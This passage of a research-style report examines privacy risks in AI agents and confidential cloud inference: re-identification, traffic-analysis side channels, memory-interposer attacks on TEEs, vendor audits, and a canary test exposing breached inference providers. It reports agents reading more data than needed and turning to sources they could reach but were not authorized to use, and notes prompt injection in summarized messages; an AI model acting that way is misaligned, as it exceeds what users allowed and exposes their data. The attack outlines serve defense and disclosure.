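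Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they needed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with the second-highest completion rate and a fairly low rate of excess reading. Telling agents to avoid unnecessary data only partly reduced excess reading, from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better or worse.

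Since instructions are unreliable, Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting what the tools can return. The patient's mail tool could give the agent only the latest message from her doctor, and her calendar tool could show only free and busy times until the agent has to move the trip. But someone must decide in advance what each task will need.

Participants at a privacy hackathon held by OpenAI in December 2025 suggested ways to do this, which OpenAI (2026) published as untested ideas. One proposal limits an agent's database queries to records that its user has permission to open. This would help in a company but do little for the patient, who has permission to open everything in her own mailbox. Another would let users set permissions for each purpose on their own device, where software could block an agent's request or answer it with invented data.

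Agents can break limits that exist only as rules. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes between the sources an agent is authorized to use and those it can reach. When agents lacked information they needed, they turned to more sensitive sources that they could open but were not authorized to use. A strict rule might therefore make matters worse unless the software also blocks access to the forbidden records.

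### What cleaned text still reveals

Removing names does not make text anonymous. An average US postcode area has about 10,000 residents, roughly 5,000 of them female. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, so a full birth date, a sex and a postcode usually match only one person. Replacing the birth date with "in her forties" leaves about 600 women. Few of them will have a new referral to an endocrinologist and a work trip to Chicago in the same two weeks, so text that mentions both could still identify someone.

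The provider seldom needs to work out its own customer's identity this way, because she is logged in. Redaction therefore protects the client and colleagues in her calendar more than it hides her identity, unless the app also uses anonymous tokens and a relay like those in Apple's system.

Models can also infer facts that nobody wrote down. Staab and others, cited by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, found that language models can infer a wide range of personal attributes from large collections of ordinary text. Some of the PrivacyPeek cases test the same ability, for example by letting an agent see a list of purchases that suggests a pregnancy. When asked a follow-up question after finishing such tasks, agents revealed the sensitive conclusion 53% of the time on average, the highest rate for any type of case in the test. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that an agent can leave out a fact but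 disclose enough context for the recipient to deduce it from what the recipient already knows. A provider with months of a user's logs would already know a lot that it could use to make such deductions.

The main contrary evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had two other models try to recover the missing details from the edited prompts. The models correctly guessed 2.7–7.7% of the deleted details and 5.6–14.9% of the generalized ones. On one set of chatbot requests, editing reduced their success rate from 90.3% to zero for names and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations.

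The test is too narrow to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that their method prevents indirect inference. The attacking models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were much weaker than today's. They worked from a single message and had to guess the original wording. A provider that wanted to know about the patient's health would not need the exact words of her diagnosis, and it would have all five requests to work from.

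### When the request is the secret

Some information cannot be removed, because the task consists of acting on it. Suppose 1% of an agent's users have a newly suspected thyroid disorder, half of them ask the agent to find an endocrinologist, and one in 500 of the other users does the same. Such a request multiplies the odds that the user has a suspected thyroid disorder by 0.5/0.002 = 250. The odds rise from 1:99 to 250:99, so the provider can be about 72% sure that the user has one. Deleting the patient's name, birth date, insurance number and blood values from the letter doesn't change this calculation.

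Differential privacy with ε = 1.1 would cap the multiplier at 3 and keep the probability below 3%, but it would do so by making the agent ask for the wrong specialist most of the time. Any message that reliably leads to the right doctor must also reveal something about the illness. Data minimization has the same limit, since its legal definition allows the agent to disclose the specialty when the search needs it.

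Later tasks can reveal more. If the patient asks the agent next month to reorder levothyroxine, the standard drug for an underactive thyroid, the provider can infer the diagnosis even if it never received the letter.

The patient's device could avoid much of this by looking up endocrinologists in a downloaded directory and asking the cloud model only to clear two hours in her calendar within the next two weeks. The provider would then have much less reason to suspect a thyroid disorder.

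## Laboratory attacks: what traffic patterns and hardware still reveal

Encryption hides a message's text, but whoever carries the message can still see its length, timing and destination. Researchers have measured how much an observer can learn from these alone, and others have attacked the chips meant to keep the text hidden during inference. A laboratory attack can show that a leak exists under certain conditions, but not that anyone has used it against real people.

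### Topics from packet sizes

Most chat services stream their answers, which means that the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Web encryption adds only a constant *C* to the size of each piece:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

If a server streamed "endo", "crin" and "ologist" separately, someone watching the café's Wi-Fi would see packets of 4 + *C*, 4 + *C* and 7 + *C* bytes. In 2024, Weiss and others used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers.

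In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) attempted an easier task, identifying conversations about one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on 20 versions held back from training.

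For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall, where guessing would score about 50%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%) were among the most resistant. Gemini sends many tokens at once, which hides the lengths of individual words.

Someone scanning a whole country's traffic would need a very low rate of false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic, an observer could find a fifth of those conversations on the same 17 models with no false alarms. But the published figures imply that the test included only about 2,300 ordinary questions, so a single false alarm would have cut the projected precision from 100% to under 5%. Those questions were also about topics like rainbows and plant cells, so the test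 doesn't show that an observer could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random-length text to each streamed piece, as Cloudflare had done after the work by Weiss and others. This padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on a model hosted by Microsoft. Even this small drop matters, because models with scores near 92% typically produced about 40 false alarms for every real find when the observer tried to find a tenth of the rare conversations. McDonald and Bar Or think an attack on padded traffic is probably impractical with current techniques, though better ones could change that.

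An agent's app doesn't need to show a tool call word by word, so it could receive each call whole. Someone watching the traffic could still see the call's total length and the waiting time.

Private inference doesn't remove this leak. The provider can't decrypt the patient's request, but it can observe the encrypted packets as they cross its network to the trusted execution environment (TEE). If the server streams its answers, the provider could try the same kind of classification. In Apple's design, the relay hides the patient's IP address, so the provider might learn that somebody had asked about a thyroid disorder without learning who. This protection depends on the relay, and auditors found a timing leak in Google's relay.

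### Why a sequence of steps reveals more

A single answer gives an observer one traffic pattern to study, whereas the patient's agent produces five requests, plus the traffic to every site it contacts, in an order that follows from her task. In *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, a burst of packets appears near the start of each new action, which could help an observer separate the steps.

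Each step is a further clue, and independent clues multiply. Let *L*ᵢ be how many times more likely the pattern of step *i* is for a user with a suspected thyroid disorder than for one without. Then

odds after *n* steps = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Suppose 1% of users have a suspected thyroid disorder, and each pattern is three times as likely for them as for other users. Seeing one step raises the observer's estimate that a user has a suspected disorder from 1% to about 3%, and seeing five raises it to about 71%. The actual increase from five steps would be somewhat smaller because the clues overlap. For example, an agent that searches for a clinic will probably visit one next.

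The most detailed measurement comes from *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents that run on the user's own machine and research questions on the web. An observer such as an internet provider could see which domains the agent contacted and when, but not the pages or the search terms. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains for each question, and many of these visits did not improve the final report.

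From this trace alone, the attack recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts, by the team's own measure of similarity. That measure compares meaning, so the observer would learn roughly what the user asked, not the exact words. Over several sessions, the attack inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, including gender, religion and political ideology. It remained effective when 40% of the trace was missing.

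Running the agent locally makes this problem worse, because all the browsing goes through the user's own connection. If the patient asked a local agent what might cause a TSH of 9.8, no model provider would see the question, but her internet provider could see a rapid series of visits to thyroid clinics and patient forums. A person reading about the same subject would visit far fewer sites.

The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that the domain names are visible, though encrypted lookups can partly hide them. A VPN hides these names from the internet provider but shows them to the VPN company. If the browsing happens inside a TEE in a data center, the data center's operator can see the destinations instead.

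Jeong and colleagues also tested defenses that mixed in decoy questions or steered the agent towards general-purpose sites and the model's own knowledge. These made the attack 29% less effective on average and barely affected the quality of the reports. For the patient, an encyclopedia's page on thyroid disorders would be a safer source than a thyroid clinic's website, because the observer would see only the encyclopedia's domain.

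Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond research agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites AgentPrint, which identified the agent behind encrypted traffic with a score of 0.866 out of 1. It also cites a benchmark in which classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and could detect a team of agents' task "even from a single agent's traffic". *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers 2,838 multi-agent tasks, including cases where the observer sees only some of the agents. According to the same benchmark, *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) found that an agent's encrypted browsing can reveal what kind of person it is working for. The agent in that study never logged in or paid for anything, so the result may not carry over to errands like the patient's.

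These attacks require an observer to be on the network path and have classifiers trained for each agent and provider, and they yield only probabilities. An employer that wants to find unapproved agents is on that path and has a reason to make the effort.

### Caches that answer too quickly

An agent resends its whole history with every request. To avoid processing the same text each time, providers cache the model's intermediate results and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way, which makes the answer faster. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast answer can infer that someone else recently sent the same text.

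*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The danger to the patient's letter is probably small, because a stranger would have to guess its wording. A form letter in which only the diagnosis varies would be easier to guess.

Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organization, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). This separation protects customers only if the provider can tell them apart. Fahey raises the possibility that OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, undoes the protection by sending different people's requests under shared credentials. The provider might then treat them all as one organization with one cache.

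A TEE alone doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because a server that handles several users at once can also mix their caches, as with the shared picture store on Solstone's cloud server.

### Encrypted memory without dates

The most serious attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026 exploited a tradeoff in how servers encrypt memory. Intel's older SGX protected individual programs, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. To cover that much memory at an acceptable speed, the designers gave up some of the protections of stronger encryption.

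As a result, the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognize repeats and gradually work out what they mean. The processor also can't check whether the data is up to date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker stops the owner from writing a new line, the old line remains and still looks genuine.

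An attacker exploits either weakness by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Chips affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to the motherboard and a device costing about $50 | Protected data on Intel, forged attestations on AMD |
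| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access, to listen only | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA GPUs indirectly | Physical access, control of the operating system, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Secret keys, including attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the server's software, and $159 in parts | Protected data and forged attestations on Intel TDX; interference with protected machines on AMD |

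Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the first two attacks as specific to one generation of its server processors, with DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published on October 28, 2025, also works on newer machines. They extracted attestation keys even from "fully updated machines in trusted status", as The Hacker News (2025) quotes them. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the team forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and that it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. With the stolen keys, the team could also run AI software without any protection on NVIDIA GPUs and still pass the check for protected GPUs.

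DDRop, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, changes what the server's memory contains by making the server lose updates, whereas TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. On Intel TDX, the team switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original state. The victim's attestation looked the same afterwards. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the debug-mode attack worked only in TDX's default mode, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestations in the stricter mode too.

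The patient's letter could leak in two ways. An attacker could read protected data by tampering with the server that handles her request, but Apple's relay and anonymous tokens make it hard to steer her request to a compromised server. An attacker who can forge attestations doesn't need to find the right server. A machine running software that copies every letter could present the measurement of an approved program. Her phone would find that program in the transparency log and send the letter.

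### When the attacker owns the building

Attacks that need physical access matter to a patient who uses private inference to keep her letter from the company that runs the servers, because that company can open the machines whenever it likes. It also controls the ordinary server software, and TEE.fail and DDRop require that control as well as physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection about physical access, arguing that confidential computing should protect data "even from the cloud provider". Many customers have less reason to worry about such attacks, because few strangers could get to a server in Amazon's or Google's data center.

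Such attacks do not require the company's management to take part. KU Leuven (2025) mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, and says the attack leaves no trace. DDRop also lists tampering during delivery and legally compelled access.

Still, a technician who tampers with hardware takes a much greater risk than an employee who looks up a stored chat. The technician has to open the machine and install an interposer, which anyone else who opens the machine can see. An interposer also can't capture data from before it was installed. If OpenAI had run ChatGPT this way and kept no logs, an interposer could not have recovered the older chats that the New York Times wanted. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks economically unviable. Now that the parts cost $159, the price of equipment no longer deters attackers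 much, and the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught.

### What a second root of trust adds

Apple requires at least two roots of trust in Google's data centers, and none of the four attacks targeted Google's Titan chip, so a technician who could forge Intel's signature would still have to defeat a second root of trust. That requirement and Apple's ledger of approved machines are together a substantial obstacle to an outsider or a lone insider.

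These safeguards help less if the concern is that Google itself might read the data, because Google makes the Titan chip and owns the machines listed in the ledger. If Google were willing to misuse Titan, the protection would depend on the other vendor's root of trust, and TEE.fail and DDRop show that physical access can defeat Intel's. Apple requires that outsiders be able to inspect the firmware and the host's operating system, which would make such a scheme harder to hide, but software inspection can't reveal a circuit board under a memory module.

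More signatures also don't stop an attacker from reading the memory of a machine that booted the correct software. In the DDRop attack on debug mode, the victim was running exactly the software named in its attestation. A second root of trust would have correctly confirmed this while the attacker copied the data.

Apple's original servers use its own chips, which none of the four teams attacked. That may be because the chips are safer, or only because researchers can't buy an Apple server and take it apart. Apple also photographs server components before sealing, which is a more direct defense because an inspector could spot an interposer planted during delivery.

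### Fixes, exclusions and software attacks

Intel and AMD have declined to fix the memory attacks of 2025. In its reply to TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason and says it plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that both companies had also called Battering RAM out of scope. Arm, whose TEE design might be open to a similar attack, took the same position, Red Hot Cyber reports. The DDRop team informed Intel and AMD before publishing.

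The chip's threat model assumes that nobody tampers with the wires between processor and memory. It is reasonable for a chip maker to state such limits, but they mean the chip alone can't support another company's promise that even the data center's owner can't read the user's data. That promise also depends on a guarantee about who can touch the machine, which the user's phone can't check.

Manufacturers have a harder time declaring software-only attacks out of scope, because a TEE is meant to resist a malicious host. *Mior* (September 2026) describes one such attack against AMD SEV-SNP. The hypervisor makes the processor skip part of its security setup without detecting the omission, and can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines or forge their attestations. A cloud operator could do this remotely.

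*SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software recover data from a protected virtual machine through traces in the processor's cache. AMD listed it in the public register of security flaws, which Intel didn't do for TEE.fail. When a manufacturer fixes such a flaw with new firmware, users' devices can refuse servers that still run the old version, as the Solstone app does.

It is less clear who is responsible for preventing TDXRay, an attack in which a malicious host infers data by watching which parts of memory a protected program uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that the software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidelines, and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says that the research reveals no new vulnerability in its products. Both replies leave prevention to whoever writes the software. Language models are a difficult case because a standard model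 looks up each token's numbers in a table, at a position that depends on the token.

No update can fix the memory weakness behind the four physical attacks, because the encryption engine is part of the chip. The stricter TDX mode would block some of what DDRop did, and operators could turn it on now. Manufacturers would have to build new processors, and probably accept slower ones, to guarantee fresh data across a server's whole memory.

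## Outside audits of the systems in service

Researchers can buy a server chip and attack it in a laboratory, but they can't enter Google's or Apple's data centers without permission. They depend on the access these companies give them to check whether the systems in service match their design documents.

Companies usually commission an audit, paying a security firm to examine their code and documents. The auditors see material that other outsiders don't, but the company sets the scope and usually decides what to publish. Apple also publishes its server software so that researchers can run it and look for flaws. Many companies add a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the system is sound or that few capable people have looked for flaws.

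An audit records what the auditors found when they examined one version of specific components on specific dates. It can't cover an update released the following week.

### NCC Group's review of Google's system

NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed Private AI Compute between April and September 2025, before its launch. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review: 21 on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public summary.

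The components that NCC Group audited included the address-hiding relay, the server that receives requests from phones, the software that sets up encrypted connections, and the transparency log. The audit excluded the phone apps and the platform built on AMD's SEV-SNP, so NCC Group didn't test the memory protection that TEE.fail and DDRop later attacked.

NCC Group's report for Google listed 11 findings, three rated medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-rated flaws would let an attacker overload the service but don't threaten privacy. The third is the timing leak in the relay. Before sending each prompt, the phone contacts Google's token issuer, which can identify the device. The prompt then reaches another Google server without the phone's address. An insider who could see the times of both events could try to link the prompt to the device, which would be easy if only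 one person were using the service at that moment.

NCC Group considered the leak hard to exploit but still called timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider might attempt one unnoticed. Google replied that the risk was theoretical, because the traffic of many users makes it hard to match a request to the person who sent it.

This is a reasonable answer for someone who occasionally summarizes a recording, but an agent sends several requests in quick succession. Suppose 1,000 devices fetch tokens just before the patient's first request, and each of the other 999 has a 1% chance of doing so again just before each of her later requests. About ten of the others would still be possible senders after the second request, and probably none after the third. The insider would need to know that the requests belong to one task, but could infer this from their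 steadily growing size.

NCC Group also found weaknesses in attestation. The connection software didn't check a complete record of the opening exchange between phone and server, which might allow attacks on the protocol, a risk NCC Group rated low. One function would have reported success even if no attestation had passed. This shouldn't happen in normal operation, so the consultants recorded it as an observation, not a finding. Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to validate the keys that sign approved software, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted an attacker's key.

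Some of the evidence came from Google's demonstrations. NCC Group's consultants lacked permission to inspect crash data, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that none of them saved a copy of its memory. The consultants had to trust the tools they saw on the screen, and they couldn't confirm Google's claim that only those three programs process raw user data. They also didn't retest any fixes for the public report, although Google said it was working on the findings.

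NCC Group concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data. Google could make its internal attestation service approve a modified server that copies every request. The firm considered this unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips can always add a hidden channel. NCC Group also knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out.

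That last judgment is questionable. In Apple's and Meta's designs, phones check public records, so approving a modified server would at least leave a trace. Google later moved towards this approach.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's system

Meta hired two firms to examine Private Processing, and both checked Meta's fixes. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six consultants from Trail of Bits, a US security firm, in February 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports on NCC Group's review in the first half of that year.

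| Audit | Effort | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Fully fixed at last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | 12 engineer-weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 of 28 |
| NCC Group on WhatsApp | 115 person-days | 0 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| NCC Group on Google | 100 person-days | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No retest |

The severity ratings aren't comparable between firms. For example, both firms found that WhatsApp's app accepted whatever security patch level a server's firmware reported, without checking it against AMD's certificate. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low.

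Several of the most serious flaws would have let an attacker access messages while attestation still passed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to run code that copied every message without the app detecting it. Attestations also carried no proof that they were recent, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation to impersonate it indefinitely.

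Meta fixed these flaws before launch, and Hess and colleagues found no sign that user data was available to Meta during processing or remained afterwards. But Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to contain similar flaws.

Meta only partly fixed two of the findings that Hess and colleagues rated high. It now publishes a fingerprint of each server chip's certificate, but outsiders can't confirm that the chips are free of tampering. Its server software still lacks fully reproducible builds.

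Both firms also reported that message sizes leak information. Meta accepted this risk, telling the auditors that a sophisticated attacker would learn very little, and only about unidentified users.

Neither audit covered the relay company's services, and the Trail of Bits team didn't attempt physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public records listed the identity of each chip. But such a list doesn't stop Meta, which owns the machines, from attacking their hardware, and the TEE.fail attack two months later showed how cheap hardware attacks had become.

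The software was changing too. When NCC Group retested it on April 10, 2025, the app accepted approvals of server software for up to 90 days. Hess and colleagues, who made their last check in late May, report a limit of three weeks for the main server images. Meta presumably shortened the limit between the two checks.

These results apply to a service that summarizes messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues didn't consider malicious instructions hidden in a message a serious risk, because the model had no access to sensitive functions and could do little more than write a misleading summary. They warned that such a summary could contain a link that leaks the conversation, a problem they later marked as fixed. Hidden instructions could do far more harm through an agent that can send email or fill in forms. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* also has a section on web search, which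 neither audit covered.

### Apple's research program

Trail of Bits' *PCC* dates from the week in 2024 when Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, before Apple had released any code. The firm called the security design excellent but had several reservations. Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees. Apple's custom chips would be difficult or impossible for outsiders to analyze. Some Apple graphics processors, unlike NVIDIA's, were still vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that could let someone sharing a machine read another user's model output. Nobody outside Apple knew which details the servers' logs would contain.

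Apple later released much of what researchers needed to examine the software. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can download each release, send test requests to demonstration models, modify the software and check that the transparency log is consistent. Apple also published source code for some components, including the program that filters the servers' logs.

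The research environment lets researchers check the filter for themselves, but it can't reveal flaws in the physical chips because it uses a virtual Secure Enclave and a modified startup process. Apple also still controls the attestation keys for its own servers. In Google's data centers, Apple requires a second root of trust, which partly addresses that concern.

Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets someone run any code with any privileges on its servers. It offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes a user's request data, and up to $100,000 for running code that attestation doesn't cover.

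The program has produced at least one significant result, a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute found by Drinor Selmanaj of the security firm Sentry (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). Selmanaj writes in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that he found it using the research environment. An attacker who could supply a server's configuration during startup could write files with full privileges and redirect reports about the server's activity to an outside machine. One check that could have prevented this was an empty function in Apple's published source code.

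The reward equaled the maximum that Apple had listed for exposing users' data from a privileged network position. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates it medium severity and lists no known exploitation. Apple had released a fix by the time the record appeared in May 2026. Selmanaj demonstrated the flaw on a virtual copy, not on a server handling customers' requests. Attestation wouldn't have exposed the flaw because it was in approved software.

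A bounty also depends on how quickly the company can review reports. In August 2026, Apple capped the number of open reports after unchecked AI-generated findings flooded its queue. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes concerns that the cap could delay credible reports.

Apple also commissions an outside examination of how it sets up its servers and protects the information in them. The examiners publish a report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months, so the reports give some evidence of how Apple operates the system over time. But Apple says the examiners give no opinion on its AI services. A good result supports Apple's account of how it prepares and protects the machines, but doesn't show that the software handles a patient's letter correctly.

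As far as the public record shows, nobody has published an audit of the Google Cloud version or a flaw specific to it. In June 2026 Apple promised to publish all of that version's software and provide research tools, and said it would give details of the research program later in the year.

### What outsiders can check

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the requirement that "users and security researchers must be able to audit" Private Processing. In practice, outsiders' access varies considerably between the systems.

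| System | Source code | Server programs | Live machines | Records over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, at its 2025 launch | Connection software is public; approved auditors saw more | Public fingerprints only | No public access; Google gave auditors a screen-share demonstration | Public ledger, but a full check required access to Google's internal systems |
| WhatsApp, as audited in 2025 | Some open-source components | Main server images due for release to anyone who accepts the terms; models and prompts under a confidentiality agreement | Trail of Bits tested deployed machines before launch | Signed records published by Cloudflare |
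| Apple's own data centers | Selected components, under a limited license | All production releases | No public access; researchers run a virtual copy | Anyone can check the log's consistency |
| Apple in Google Cloud | Not specified | Promised | Promised, in a research mode | Software log, plus Apple's ledger of hardware |

The two firms that examined WhatsApp's system described its public record differently. Hess and colleagues called it an append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Cloudflare signed and published each approved item, but they saw no sign of the mathematical structure that normally proves an item is in such a ledger. Without that structure, users would have to trust Cloudflare not to remove an entry or hide it from some people.

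Apple currently gives the public the most access to server software, while the hired auditors of WhatsApp's system had the best access to real machines. If Apple keeps its promise about Google Cloud, independent researchers will also be able to examine live servers. But a server in research mode presumably won't handle customers' requests, so researchers would still have to rely on attestation to know what the other servers are running.

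## Field evidence: planted secrets and real breaches

Auditors see only what a company shows them during an audit. An outsider can test whether anyone reads prompts at other times by putting a secret in one and waiting for somebody to use it. A security company did this on a large scale in 2026 and caught intruders, resellers and an AI developer. Break-ins at two companies that sell private inference also became public in November, and the accounts show how such systems fail in use.

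### Two million baited prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. HD Moore, its chief research officer, created the well-known security testing tool Metasploit. His team put canary credentials into about two million prompts. A canary credential is a fake password or key planted in a text so that any use of it reveals that someone has read the text.

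According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and credentials, such as keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists passwords and server names among the bait.

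Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so the team could trace any use of it to a single request. If someone logged in with one of the keys, the team could look up which service had received it, when, and with what privacy setting.

A login is stronger evidence than a visit to a web address. A model with a search tool may open a link to answer the prompt, and security software often opens links to check them, but answering a prompt never requires logging in to a stranger's AWS account.

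### Intruders at three providers

Dragos found intruders at three or more inference providers, which are companies that host models others have trained. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The companies were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

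In the largest breach, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The intruder took every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, which suggests that the intruder was copying traffic where it first arrived. The intruder tested some of the keys within hours.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, so the thefts don't prove that these providers broke their promise not to retain data.

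Secrets from two of the providers were used on the same rented server, so one intruder seems to have been inside both. This matters for designs that split data between two operators, because the same intruder can get into both even if the operators refuse to collude.

Other inference companies had trouble at about the same time. A hack of Fireworks AI affected Uber, Notion and the coding tool Cursor, according to Whittaker (2026) in the *November 15, 2026 edition*.

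### Sellers who logged the traffic

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. On one inference marketplace, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price. Some resellers set very low prices, turned on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

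The same person tested several AWS keys, one of which had come from a different service. That service had forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. It has since told Dragos that it stopped. The team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify.

Gateways make such chains easy to build. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 companies, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). It can pick the cheapest or fastest company for each request. The patient's letter is in four of her agent's five requests, so if the gateway chose a different company each time, four companies would receive it, along with anyone they forwarded it to. A developer can prevent this by naming the provider in advance, which Dragos recommends. OpenRouter's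 default settings also allow providers that may store data, so the developer has to switch on the ZDR option to exclude them.

### Addresses taken from marked requests

Between July and October, one Chinese AI lab's systems opened secret web addresses planted in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection", so the marks evidently gave no protection. Prompts sent to US companies that host the lab's models triggered the same visits, so choosing an American host would not have kept a customer's data away from the lab.

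The Dragos article doesn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed data from users who had opted out of retention. OpenRouter also warned its customers by email that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models. According to 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026), the test addresses received visits 40 to 130 hours after the prompts.

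On November 24, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the affected requests had the ZDR mark. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. It also said that, apart from the visits, it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

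This explanation is plausible for the automatic visits, which could come days late if the system processes its logs in batches. But it also means that MiniMax stored part of the text of ZDR requests. The address may be the most sensitive part for an agent's user. If the doctor's letter contained a private link to the patient's test results, anyone who opened the link could read them.

The explanation fits another of Dragos's observations less well. A program on a different cloud tried to copy private code repositories, but only those mentioned in prompts sent to this lab's models. A system that checks links for danger has no obvious reason to copy a repository.

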